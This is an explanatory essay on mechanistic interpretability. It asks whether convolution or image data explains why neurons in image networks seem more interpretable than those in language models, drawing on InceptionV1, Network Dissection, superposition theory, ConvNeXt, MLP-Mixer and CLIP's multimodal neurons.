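# Architecture or image data: what vision transformers and CLIP show about interpretable neurons

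## The reported gap between image networks and language models

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers in between mean. Much of this research has started with single neurons, the smallest candidates for meaningful parts, and tried to describe in a few words what makes each one respond. Researchers have often reported success with convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition through the 2010s, but mostly failure with language models.

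Image networks and language models differ in both architecture and training data, so comparing them cannot by itself show which difference explains the reported gap. Vision transformers (ViTs) help separate the two explanations because they share most of their design with language models but learn from images. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, also helps because its released versions include both convolutional and transformer image encoders.

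### Neurons, channels and MLP layers

A neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 outputs 5 for inputs of 3 and 1. For inputs of 1 and 4, the weighted sum is −2, so it outputs 0. A neuron's output is called its activation, and a layer's activations form a vector, a list with one coordinate per neuron.

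A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights at every position in an image, multiplying each weight by the pixel beneath it and adding the results. For example, a 3×3 grid might have +1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right. The sum is zero over plain grey and large where a bright area on the left meets a dark area on the right. Sliding the grid across the picture produces a map of these edges, called a channel. Real channels combine the maps of many earlier channels. Since a single set of weights produces the whole map, researchers usually treat a channel as one unit, often averaging it over positions, and in work on convolutional networks "neuron" commonly means a channel.

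An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer computes a wide hidden layer of neurons, each with a nonlinearity, and then outputs weighted sums of those neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the absolute value as a small example: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x = −3, one hidden neuron outputs 0, the other outputs 3, and the output step adds them. People who ask whether a transformer's neurons are interpretable usually mean these hidden neurons.

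### From patches to transformer blocks

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. A ViT does something similar with images. According to Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, it cuts the image into non-overlapping patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, and maps that list linearly to a vector. It also adds position information and puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front. In one of Joseph's examples, the resulting sequence has 50 entries, one for each of the 49 patches and one for the class token.

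From there, a vision transformer works in nearly the same way as a language model. Each transformer block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. Both layers add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later blocks take as input. At the end, a classifier uses the class token to score each possible category, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

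In a ViT, a patch can draw on every other patch, whereas a token in a typical language model can draw only on earlier tokens. An ordinary ViT also predicts one label for the whole image, while a language model predicts the next token. The MLP layers, however, serve the same function in both. A ViT reuses its MLP weights at every patch, so a hidden neuron produces a coarse map over the image, much as a convolutional channel does, but it doesn't take input directly from neighbouring positions as the channel does.

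### How researchers interpret a neuron

The easiest way to interpret a neuron is to run a large set of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. If they all show dog snouts, "dog snout" is a reasonable first guess. It could be wrong, because the top images leave out those that activate the neuron moderately, and because dog snouts usually appear with fur and eyes, which the neuron may be responding to instead.

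Synthetic images help researchers tell which of several features that occur together activates a neuron. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes the usual technique, feature visualization, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. The evidence is causal because each change to the noise is there because it raised the activation. Researchers use ablation to test the neuron's effect on the output, setting the neuron to zero and seeing what changes. If a neuron detects right-facing dog heads, removing it should harm the recognition of right-facing dogs more than the recognition of teapots.

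In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards a slightly circular one, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. In the network being studied, the feature may instead correspond to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic.

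Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, is one proposed cause of polysemantic neurons. It is possible because a space with n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions but vastly more that are almost perpendicular. Features stored this way overlap slightly, so they interfere with each other when they appear together. Elhage and colleagues showed this with a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, because a network can spread a few features across many neurons even when it has enough neurons to represent them separately.

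The comparison also depends on whether features have any reason to line up with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues say a layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture singles out its coordinates, typically a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. Channels and hidden MLP neurons form privileged bases, but the residual stream does not, since one could rotate it, undo the rotation in the surrounding weights, and have the same model. Comparing channels with MLP neurons is therefore fair in this respect.

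### Where the claim comes from

The best-known claim that neurons in image networks are usually understandable comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) in *Zoom In*, an essay mostly about InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They wrote that "thousands of hours of studying individual neurons" had led them to believe that understandable neurons are "the typical case". They added in parentheses that in some cases another direction in the layer was understandable instead. The essay does not compare image networks with language models.

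That comparison appears two years later in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Olah also co-wrote. Elhage and colleagues wrote that in large language models "it actually seems rare for neurons to correspond to clean features", and they asked why clean neurons are common in some models and "vanishingly rare" in others. They also said that, in their experience, neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic.

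Both statements are impressions from people who had looked at a great many neurons. That experience makes the statements somewhat credible, but neither is based on a sample of neurons scored the same way in both kinds of network. Counts for language models came later, from separate studies that used different methods.

### The evidence from InceptionV1

The best-studied neurons in InceptionV1 are its curve detectors, in the early layer mixed3b. They respond to curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each detector in the family responds to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these units detect curves. Feature visualization produces curves, and the ImageNet images that activate the units most contain curves at the expected angle. Artificial curves also activate the units, while straight lines and sharp corners do not produce strong responses.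 When an image is rotated, one detector stops responding as the detector for the next orientation starts.

The remaining arguments concern the weights. The 5×5 grids that link earlier curve detectors to later ones have positive weights laid out along a curve, and later units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as one would expect. The researchers also wrote the weights by hand from their understanding of the algorithm, and in *Curve Circuits* (2021) these handmade neurons approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is about as strong as evidence for a neuron's meaning gets, and *Curve Detectors* even claims that the units have no meaningful secondary function.

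Researchers have studied other neurons less exhaustively. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. A unit in a later layer responds to dog heads in any pose, and the network builds such units by combining separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. Olah and colleagues also saw curve and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but they called their evidence that features recur across networks anecdotal.

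These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show what share of InceptionV1's neurons respond to a single feature. The same essay also gives counterexamples. One neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Another neuron, in layer mixed4c, detects cars from windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Elhage and colleagues later noted that the fraction of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth.

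Later work using sparse autoencoders, models trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, further complicates the claim that image neurons are interpretable. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found curve detectors that were absent from the known family of neurons, so even this prominent example was incomplete at the level of single neurons. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes superposition as seemingly prevalent in the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. The claim was always about many image neurons, and it fits the early layers best.

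### The unit counts of Network Dissection

The actual counts come from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which scores each channel against 1,197 visual concepts, from colours to objects and scenes. It uses images in which people have labelled most of these concepts pixel by pixel. For each concept, it compares the region where the channel's activation is in its top 0.5% with the region where the concept appears. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A channel counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04.

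An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If a channel's regions and the lamps in the data set each cover 100,000 pixels and overlap on only 8,000, the IoU is 8,000/192,000, or about 0.042, and the channel counts as a lamp detector. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in the best-scoring network only a small fraction of units scores above 0.04, that the best published examples reach about 0.30, and that the method does not test whether the network uses a unit for the concept it matches. The method can also miss interpretable channels, since it does not count one that responds cleanly to something missing from the concept list.

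Bau and colleagues also used human judges to assess units in a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, raters saw 15 images marked with the regions that most activated it and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. A unit counted as interpretable if raters agreed with a description that people had written for it in an earlier study.

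| AlexNet layer | Interpretable units | Share | Automatic label accepted, among interpretable units |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 71% |

Across all five layers, 882 of 1,376 units (64%) passed the test. The share is highest in the deepest layer, which seems at odds with the report that InceptionV1 gets more polysemantic with depth. The networks differ, but the test may explain part of the discrepancy. Raters saw only the regions that activated each unit most, so a unit with a second meaning that appears only at moderate activation would still pass.

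In their most telling experiment, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer carries the same information, and a network that undoes the rotation afterwards classifies just as well, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Concepts in this layer therefore line up with individual channels far more than they would by chance. The result is for one convolutional layer, and because the method needs labelled pixels, it can't provide a comparable number for a language model.

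### Two explanations

One explanation for the gap is convolution. A convolutional channel applies the same weights to small neighbourhoods across the whole image, which favours local patterns that recur across images, and later layers can combine these into larger ones. In a transformer, attention can bring in information from any position, and every MLP layer reads from a residual stream that has no privileged basis. Hidden MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, as channels do, so transformers also give features a reason to align with neurons. The explanation therefore has to rest on locality, on the reuse of weights over neighbourhoods, or on how the residual stream affects the inputs. Design choices could plausibly matter this much, since in Bau and colleagues' tests, adding batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training, markedly reduced the number of detectors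 while accuracy barely changed.

The other explanation is that image data makes neurons easier to interpret. Edges and curves appear in almost every photograph, while text has many features that rarely occur. Elhage and colleagues estimate that a particular minor public figure, for example, is mentioned in well under one token in a million. Rare features seldom occur together, so a network loses little by representing several of them with the same neurons. In their absolute-value experiment with 100 features and 40 neurons, every neuron represented a single feature when features were common, and every neuron was highly polysemantic when each feature was present one time in a thousand. The same reasoning would account for polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1's deeper layers, since features such as floppy ears are rarer than edges. But extending the result from a toy network to real text is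 an extrapolation, because nobody had measured how rare features are in either images or text. The closest to a direct test in this early work compared only image networks. Bau and colleagues found more distinct detectors in networks trained on scenes than in networks of the same design trained on ImageNet's objects.

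## What each explanation predicts

A vision transformer's neurons should be about as hard to interpret as a language model's if convolution makes neurons interpretable, and about as easy as a convolutional network's channels if image data does. The result could also fall in between, and the conclusion would then depend on how one divides the gap between architecture and data.

### Splitting the gap

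Two architectures and two kinds of data make four kinds of network. The scores below are invented examples of the share of neurons in each that people can interpret.

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Transformer | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The reported gap is between convolutional image networks and transformer language models, so here it is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. One way to split this gap is to use the ViT as an intermediate step. Replacing convolution with a transformer while keeping the images lowers the score by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is the architecture effect on images. Replacing images with text while keeping the transformer lowers it by another 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which is the modality effect within transformers. By this split, architecture explains 40% of the gap and data explains 60%.

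One can also use a convolutional network trained on text as the intermediate step. The modality effect within convolutional networks is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the architecture effect on text is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The total is still 0.5, but architecture now accounts for 20% of it and data for 80%.

Both calculations are correct. They disagree because architecture makes a bigger difference for images (0.2) than for text (0.1), which statisticians call an interaction. If the convolutional text network had scored 0.5, both routes would have given 0.2 for architecture and 0.3 for data. In an extreme case, also invented, the convolutional image network scores 0.8 and the other three all score 0.3. Architecture then explains the entire gap on the route through the ViT, while data explains all of it on the route through the convolutional text network. A high score would require both convolution and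 images, so there would be no good answer to how much each contributed.

Whether the two factors interact also depends on the scale. In the table, moving from convolution to a transformer multiplies the score by 0.75 for both images and text, and moving from images to text halves it for both architectures, so the factors don't interact when effects are measured as ratios. It isn't obvious that differences are the better scale for interpretability scores, so any claim that architecture explains some percentage of the gap needs a stated route and scale.

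Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, ran a two-by-two comparison with a check for interaction. They measured how much the active MLP neurons of language models overlap between two sentences, crossing same or different word with same or different meaning. The interaction was below 0.04 in every model, and they treated the two contributions as additive. But an interaction close to 0.04 may not be negligible, since the main contrast in their largest model was only 0.041.

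The same check for the interpretability gap would need a score for convolutional text networks. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) studied the channels of two such networks, a text classifier (VDCNN) and a translation model (ByteNet). For each channel, they collected the training sentences that activated it most and broke them into words, phrases and parts of words. They fed each fragment back into the network, repeated to the length of an average sentence, and assigned the channel the three fragments that activated it most. For one channel, these were "legal", "law" and "legislative". In every dataset, sentences containing a channel's fragments activated it significantly more than random sentences did.

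This is decent evidence that channels in text networks respond to particular pieces of language. But a channel could also do well by responding to three unrelated words, because the three fragments need not have anything in common. Na and colleagues did not run the test on image networks or transformers, so their results cannot fill the gap in the table. That leaves the comparison through ViTs, which shows the effect of architecture for images but not for text.

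### Why architecture might matter

A ViT's MLP layers apply the same weights to every patch, like a 1×1 convolution, so weight sharing, the obvious candidate explanation, doesn't cleanly separate ViTs from convolutional networks. Larger convolutions add locality, since an early channel can only respond to patterns that fit inside a small area. According to *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, attention lets a ViT combine information from the whole image in its early layers, and its representations are more uniform from layer to layer than those of convolutional networks. If locality keeps neurons interpretable, the architecture effect should be largest in early layers, because channels deep in a convolutional network also take in much of the image.

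Activation functions also differ. Most convolutional networks use ReLU, while ViTs and many language models use GELU, a smoother function that can output small negative values (about −0.16 for an input of −1). Both are usually applied to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this explanation with an experiment on a small image network of 24 neurons, in which the activation function acted along 48 directions that were not the neurons' own axes. After training, the representations clustered around those directions.

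This explains why alignment is possible in both architectures, but it does not show that ReLU and GELU encourage it equally. The choice of activation function can matter. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) raised the share of interpretable MLP neurons in language models by changing it (*Softmax Linear Units*). Transformers also have fewer activation functions per block, with only one, inside the MLP layer. A typical convolutional network has one after every convolution, and in a standard residual network (ResNet) a ReLU acts on the running sum at the end of each block.

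Normalization seems more likely to lower the interpretability of convolutional networks than to raise it. Many of them use batch normalization, which reduced the number of detectors in experiments by Bau and colleagues. They guessed that it evens out the scales of different directions and so makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training. Transformers use layer normalization instead. If batch normalization does harm interpretability, it should narrow the gap between convolutional networks and transformers.

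In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis, so an MLP neuron would have to extract its inputs from arbitrary mixtures. In trained transformers, however, some coordinates do stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) rules out layer normalization and rounding errors as causes and tentatively attributes the effect to Adam, an optimizer that scales the training step separately for each weight. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* reports that the effect disappears in a small language model trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no such scaling.

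The optimizer is a potential confounder, because researchers trained many of the classic convolutional networks with SGD but usually train transformers with Adam or a close relative. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) lists the optimizer, along with activation functions and the connections between neurons, as a possible influence on how representations line up. It is hard to say which way this difference biases the comparison, because a coordinate of the residual stream can stand out, for example by having unusually large values, without representing any single feature.

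Bau and colleagues also compared the last convolutional layers of several architectures. A ResNet had the most distinct detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The ResNet had both batch normalization and a residual stream, so neither feature prevents channels from being interpretable. The comparison favors the ResNet, though, because the method counts detectors and the ResNet's last layer has 2,048 channels, while AlexNet's has 256.

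### What superposition theory says about data

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues turned the idea that rare features can share space into a small optimization problem. A network receives the values x of n features, compresses them into m numbers, and tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ. Without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

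Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum grows when their directions overlap. In a purely linear network, representing more than m features never has a net benefit. The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference, and a negative offset can also remove small positive interference.

The smallest case has two equally important features and a single number h to store them in. Suppose each feature is present with probability p and, when present, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the network uses h for one feature and always guesses the average for the other, the mean squared error is p/3 − p²/4. If it instead stores one feature as positive values of h and the other as negative values, the ReLU recovers either feature perfectly when it appears alone. Mistakes then happen only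 when both appear, and the mean squared error is p²/3.

When both features are always present, ignoring one gives an error of 0.083 and sharing gives 0.333, so the network does better to ignore one. When each is present 1% of the time, ignoring one gives an error of about 0.0033 and sharing gives about 0.00003, a hundred times less. The two errors are equal when each feature is present with probability 4/7. Real networks have far more features and neurons, but they share for the same reason. As features become rarer, the error from collisions falls with the square of their frequency, while the error from ignoring a feature falls only in proportion to it.

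What counts is the number of features the network represents, which *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes from the possibly much larger number in the data. Importance affects which features get the room. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats room as a budget and gives each feature a capacity, the fraction of a dimension devoted to it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

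Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature with a direction to itself has capacity 1. Two features stored in opposite directions have 1/2 each, and the five features of the pentagon arrangement have 2/5 each. The capacities cannot add up to more than m, and features share dimensions only when giving any of them slightly more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount. Within a single network, common and important features should therefore have cleaner neurons than rare ones, whether the network processes images or text.

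There is little evidence on whether text has more or rarer features than images. Features are sparse in both. Elhage and colleagues note that most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head, just as most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. Shi and colleagues review measurements in which token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1, so the thousandth most common token appears about a thousandth as often as the most common. If each token counts as a feature, text has a very long tail of rare features. But a language model's features also include grammar and topics, and without a matching count for images, we can't say how much longer the tail is for text.

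Some of what looks like an effect of modality could be an effect of the training task. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories needs only the features that help it tell them apart, while almost any fact about the world might help a language model predict the next word. Bau and colleagues found that a network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures developed almost no colour detectors, and that networks trained without human labels generally had many texture detectors but few object detectors. CLIP is useful here because it learns from captions, which mention far more things than a list of 1,000 categories does. If having more useful features causes more polysemanticity, CLIP's image neurons should be more polysemantic than those of an ordinary classifier of the same design and width.

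The theory also predicts that wider layers have cleaner neurons, because there is more room. Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels (also replacing the layers after it) and found many more detectors. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts. They suggested that the network may already have learned most of the concepts useful for its task, or that AlexNet may be limited in how well it can separate concepts.

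Finally, not every polysemantic neuron comes from superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that with two features and two neurons, rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. Polysemantic neurons can also be left over from the random weights that training starts with. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) suggests a cause specific to text, which is that language models split words into pieces whose meaning depends on context. A modality effect would therefore be consistent with superposition but wouldn't show that superposition caused it.

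### Clean neurons or easy judging

Image data could produce higher scores in two ways. It might lead a network to learn cleaner neurons, or it might make neurons easier for people to judge without making them any cleaner. A person can quickly see that 15 image patches all contain a curve, but it takes longer to read 15 passages and notice that they all contain, say, a clause describing music.

Both explanations predict higher scores for ViTs than for language models, so this comparison doesn't help to choose between them. To tell the explanations apart, one would have to either keep the network fixed and change how people or programs judge it, or find a measure of mixing that doesn't depend on how easily people recognize the features.

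Some existing results limit how much the ease of judging images can explain. When Bau and colleagues rotated a network's units and scored them on the same images with the same labels, the number of distinct concepts fell. It would not have fallen so far if images made any direction look meaningful. With the same scoring, they also found differences between image networks trained on different tasks, so what a network learns clearly affects its score. But a language model's neurons might still look much more interpretable if text were as easy to inspect as pictures.

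Ait Hou and Hwa found that, in text, a word with several meanings can make a neuron seem to respond to unrelated concepts. If a neuron responds to "bank" both in sentences about money and in ones about rivers, a standard measure counts two concepts, although the neuron may just be detecting the word. Across 407 words and nine transformers, sentences that used the same word in different senses had more overlap in their active neurons than sentences that expressed the same meaning with different words. For neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of pairs of activating inputs shared a word form.

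That 57% comes from a dataset built around words with several meanings, so the figure will be lower in ordinary text. When they corrected the measure for GPT-2, the correction removed the label from only about 10% of the flagged neurons, averaged over layers. They describe the correction as conservative, but by this estimate, word forms explain only a small part of why so many GPT-2 neurons look mixed.

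Crude measures can exaggerate mixing in other ways. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the overlap between positive and negative film reviews was more than 60%. But a neuron that responded only to talk about films would be active for both classes, so it would count as polysemantic.

### What changes along with convolution

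A ResNet and a ViT differ in much more than convolution. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) converted a ResNet-50 step by step towards the design of a transformer, keeping convolution throughout. They first changed the training recipe, using AdamW (a variant of Adam), heavier distortion of the training images, and 300 passes through the data instead of 90. These changes alone raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then cut the image into patches at the start, gave each channel its own 7×7 filter, widened the hidden layers, replaced ReLU with GELU and batch normalization with layer normalization, and removed most of the activation and normalization steps. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%, so nearly half of the improvement came from training rather than architecture.

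Swapping ReLU for GELU made no difference to accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure interpretability. Any of these changes might affect neurons, and anyone who simply compared a ResNet with a ViT would attribute all of those effects to convolution.

| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How positions exchange information | 3×3 convolution | 7×7 convolution within each channel | attention over all patches | MLP over all patches, within each channel |
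| Width of hidden layer | narrower than the block's input | 4 times the input | 4 times the input | 4 times the input |
| Activation function | ReLU after each convolution | one GELU per block | one GELU per block | one GELU in each MLP |
| Normalization | batch | layer | layer | layer |
| Usual optimizer | SGD | AdamW | Adam or AdamW | Adam |

ConvNeXt helps test these explanations because it combines convolution with transformer-style blocks. Like a ViT's, its hidden neurons take a weighted sum of the numbers at one position and pass it through GELU. If local convolution matters most, these neurons should be about as interpretable as a ResNet's channels, but if the block style or training recipe matters more, they should be about as interpretable as a ViT's neurons. Liu and colleagues also built versions that keep the same 14×14 grid throughout, as a ViT does. The middle-sized version and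 its matching ViT both have 87 million parameters, and their accuracies are 82.0% and 81.8%, so size or accuracy would be unlikely to explain a difference in interpretability between them.

Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) introduced MLP-Mixer, which has no attention and no ordinary convolution. Each layer contains two MLPs. One mixes the values of a single channel across all the patches, and the other mixes the channels within a single patch. The second does the same job as the MLP layer in a ViT, so its hidden neurons are the ones to compare with a ViT's. If neurons need local convolution to be interpretable, Mixer's should be as hard to interpret as a ViT's. If attention makes neurons harder to interpret, Mixer's should be more interpretable.

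Tolstikhin and colleagues concede that Mixer can be called "a very special CNN" whose filters cover the entire image. Mixer also overfits more than a ViT when the training set is small. Trained on ImageNet alone, a Mixer reached 76.4% accuracy, about 3 points below a ViT of similar size, so a fair comparison should account for the training data and the resulting accuracy.

ConvNeXt and Mixer also have a privileged basis in their residual streams, which a ViT lacks because its attention moves whole vectors between patches. ConvNeXt gives each channel its own filter, and Mixer applies a GELU to each channel separately while mixing patches, so rotating the channels would change what either network computes. If both turned out to have cleaner neurons than ViTs, this shared property might be the reason. Locality could not be, because Mixer doesn't have it.

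## Case studies of multimodal neurons in CLIP's convolutional encoder

The best-known examples of abstract neurons in an image network come from CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector. Training adjusts both encoders so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of other captions. After training, CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest.

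In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. They mostly studied RN50-x4, whose image encoder is a ResNet. Since a ResNet is a convolutional network, their work changes the training but not the type of architecture, and by itself it shows nothing about transformers.

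### Finding and labelling the neurons

The neurons are channels in the encoder's last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 channels in RN50-x4. Goh and colleagues examined this layer in four CLIP models of different sizes. For each neuron, they looked at feature visualizations, the images from a large dataset that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as images.

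Ordinary feature visualization works poorly on a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, because it tends to blend them into nonsense or show only one. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a version that guides the synthetic image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text. They trained a simple classifier on an early layer to recognize the theme, then used its weights to guide the optimization.

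For a few neurons, researchers also collected images at evenly spaced levels of activation, from the most negative to the most positive, and a person sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations. Flags and country names most strongly activated one neuron for a part of Africa, but its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. Looking only at the strongest activations would have missed this.

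### The Spider-Man neuron

Neuron 244 in RN50-x4 responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of the character, to spider-themed icons, and to a picture of the word "spider". For comparison, Goh and colleagues show a person detector from InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

The variety of these images helps rule out simpler explanations. A detector for the red and blue costume would not respond to a real spider, one for eight-legged shapes would not respond to the costume, and one for the letters in "spider" would not respond to a photograph without writing. The images share a subject, or at least an association that people who write captions would recognize.

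The Spider-Man neuron also responds to other heroes and villains from the films and comics, so it is debatable whether the neuron is polysemantic. A spider and a man in a costume look little alike, but they often belong to the same topic. Goh and colleagues compare such neurons to the topic features of language models and don't count them as polysemantic.

Some cases are harder to classify. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons conjoined because the concepts overlap superficially (here, in spelling) and then diverge. They suggest that the network may have failed to distinguish the words early in training and never fully separated them, but they had not ruled out coincidence. If they are right, learning to read is an additional source of polysemantic neurons in an image network.

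### People, regions, emotions and letters

Goh and colleagues sorted the neurons into families by hand. The person family includes a neuron for Donald Trump, the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model. They labelled about 650 images to study this neuron. Among images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump, including caricatures and campaign hats. Mike Pence activated it more weakly. Before the ReLU, its activation was strongly negative for images of some musicians, video games and civil rights activists.

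The 90% figure measures how often a very strong activation indicates Trump, not how often a picture of Trump produces one. Goh and colleagues therefore also searched for photographs of various public figures speaking at microphones and compared the neuron's responses. Photographs of Trump produced the strongest responses, and those of his associates tended to come next.

Region neurons respond to place names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and the faces of a region's most common ethnic group. Many also respond to their region on an unlabelled world map. In RN50-x4, 64 neurons had only geographic words among their top five. Goh and colleagues estimated that about 4% of neurons are regional, or perhaps 8% under a looser definition.

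CLIP also has dozens of emotion neurons. The happiness neuron, for example, responds to smiles and to words like "joy". CLIP can recognize many more emotions by combining neurons, and "bored" is roughly "relaxed" plus "grumpy". Goh and colleagues tested these combinations by giving the model a blank image, raising the activation of the top neuron for an emotion, and checking that the score for the emotion's name went up. This is good causal evidence that the neurons affect the output in line with their labels, but it covers only the emotion combinations they displayed.

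A smaller family of neurons responds to spelling. A neuron for "-ing" responds according to roughly how many letters must change to produce that string, and it works across different font sizes and rotations of the text.

### Captions, convolution and pictures of words

These case studies show that a convolutional network trained with captions can develop neurons for concepts far more abstract than edges, textures and object parts. To match a picture with its caption, the encoder may need to identify who is in the picture, where it comes from or which film it refers to.

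It is less clear which part of the training matters. CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in its images as well as its training signal. Its images came from the internet, where comics, logos, memes and screenshots are common, and a network can't learn to read from photographs that contain no writing. Goh and colleagues also examined an earlier version of CLIP that learned to predict captions word by word, and its features seemed similar. CLIP's matching objective is therefore an unlikely cause, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of captions from the effect of internet images.

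Goh and colleagues acknowledge that older models may contain similar neurons that nobody has found.

The word "text" can also mislead here. CLIP's image encoder receives pixels that form letters, whereas a language model receives words as tokens. When neuron 244 responds to the written word "spider", it is therefore responding to image data, although recognizing a written word is impressive for a convolutional network. CLIP's text encoder is a transformer that does process tokens, but Goh and colleagues focused on the image encoder.

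These case studies therefore can't show whether image data or architecture makes neurons easier to interpret. Multimodal neurons don't require convolution, though, since *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports them in the MLP layers of a language model connected to an image encoder.

### The share of interpretable neurons

As with InceptionV1, we can't infer how common striking neurons are from a selection of them. Two hundred excellent examples would be less than 8% of the layer in RN50-x4.

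OpenAI, which developed CLIP, described the majority of neurons in RN50-x4 as readily interpretable. A side note to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* supports this kind of claim with a check of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. The researchers classified 76% as interpretable, 18% as polysemantic but with interpretable parts, and 6% as not yet interpretable. With a sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%.

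This is much better evidence than the gallery, and it suggests that most neurons in this layer make some sense to people who study them. But the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for how generous the judges were, and the Spider-Man neuron shows how much that could matter. Someone who insisted on a narrower concept might count several of the interpretable neurons as polysemantic.

The figure matches Bau and colleagues' 76% for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, but this means little because Goh and colleagues classified neurons using their own, broader notion of a concept.

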